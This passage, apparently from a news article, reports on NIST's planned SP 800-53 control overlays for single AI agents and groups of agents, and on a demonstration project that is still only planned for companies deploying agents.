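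NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The proposed overlays include one for single agents and one for groups of agents. So far, NIST has released an outline only of the overlay for predictive systems, which doesn't cover agents.

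According to the notice for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November, the demonstration project was still only planned. Companies already deploying agents can follow NIST's recommended standards, but they don't yet have a worked NIST example of how to combine them.
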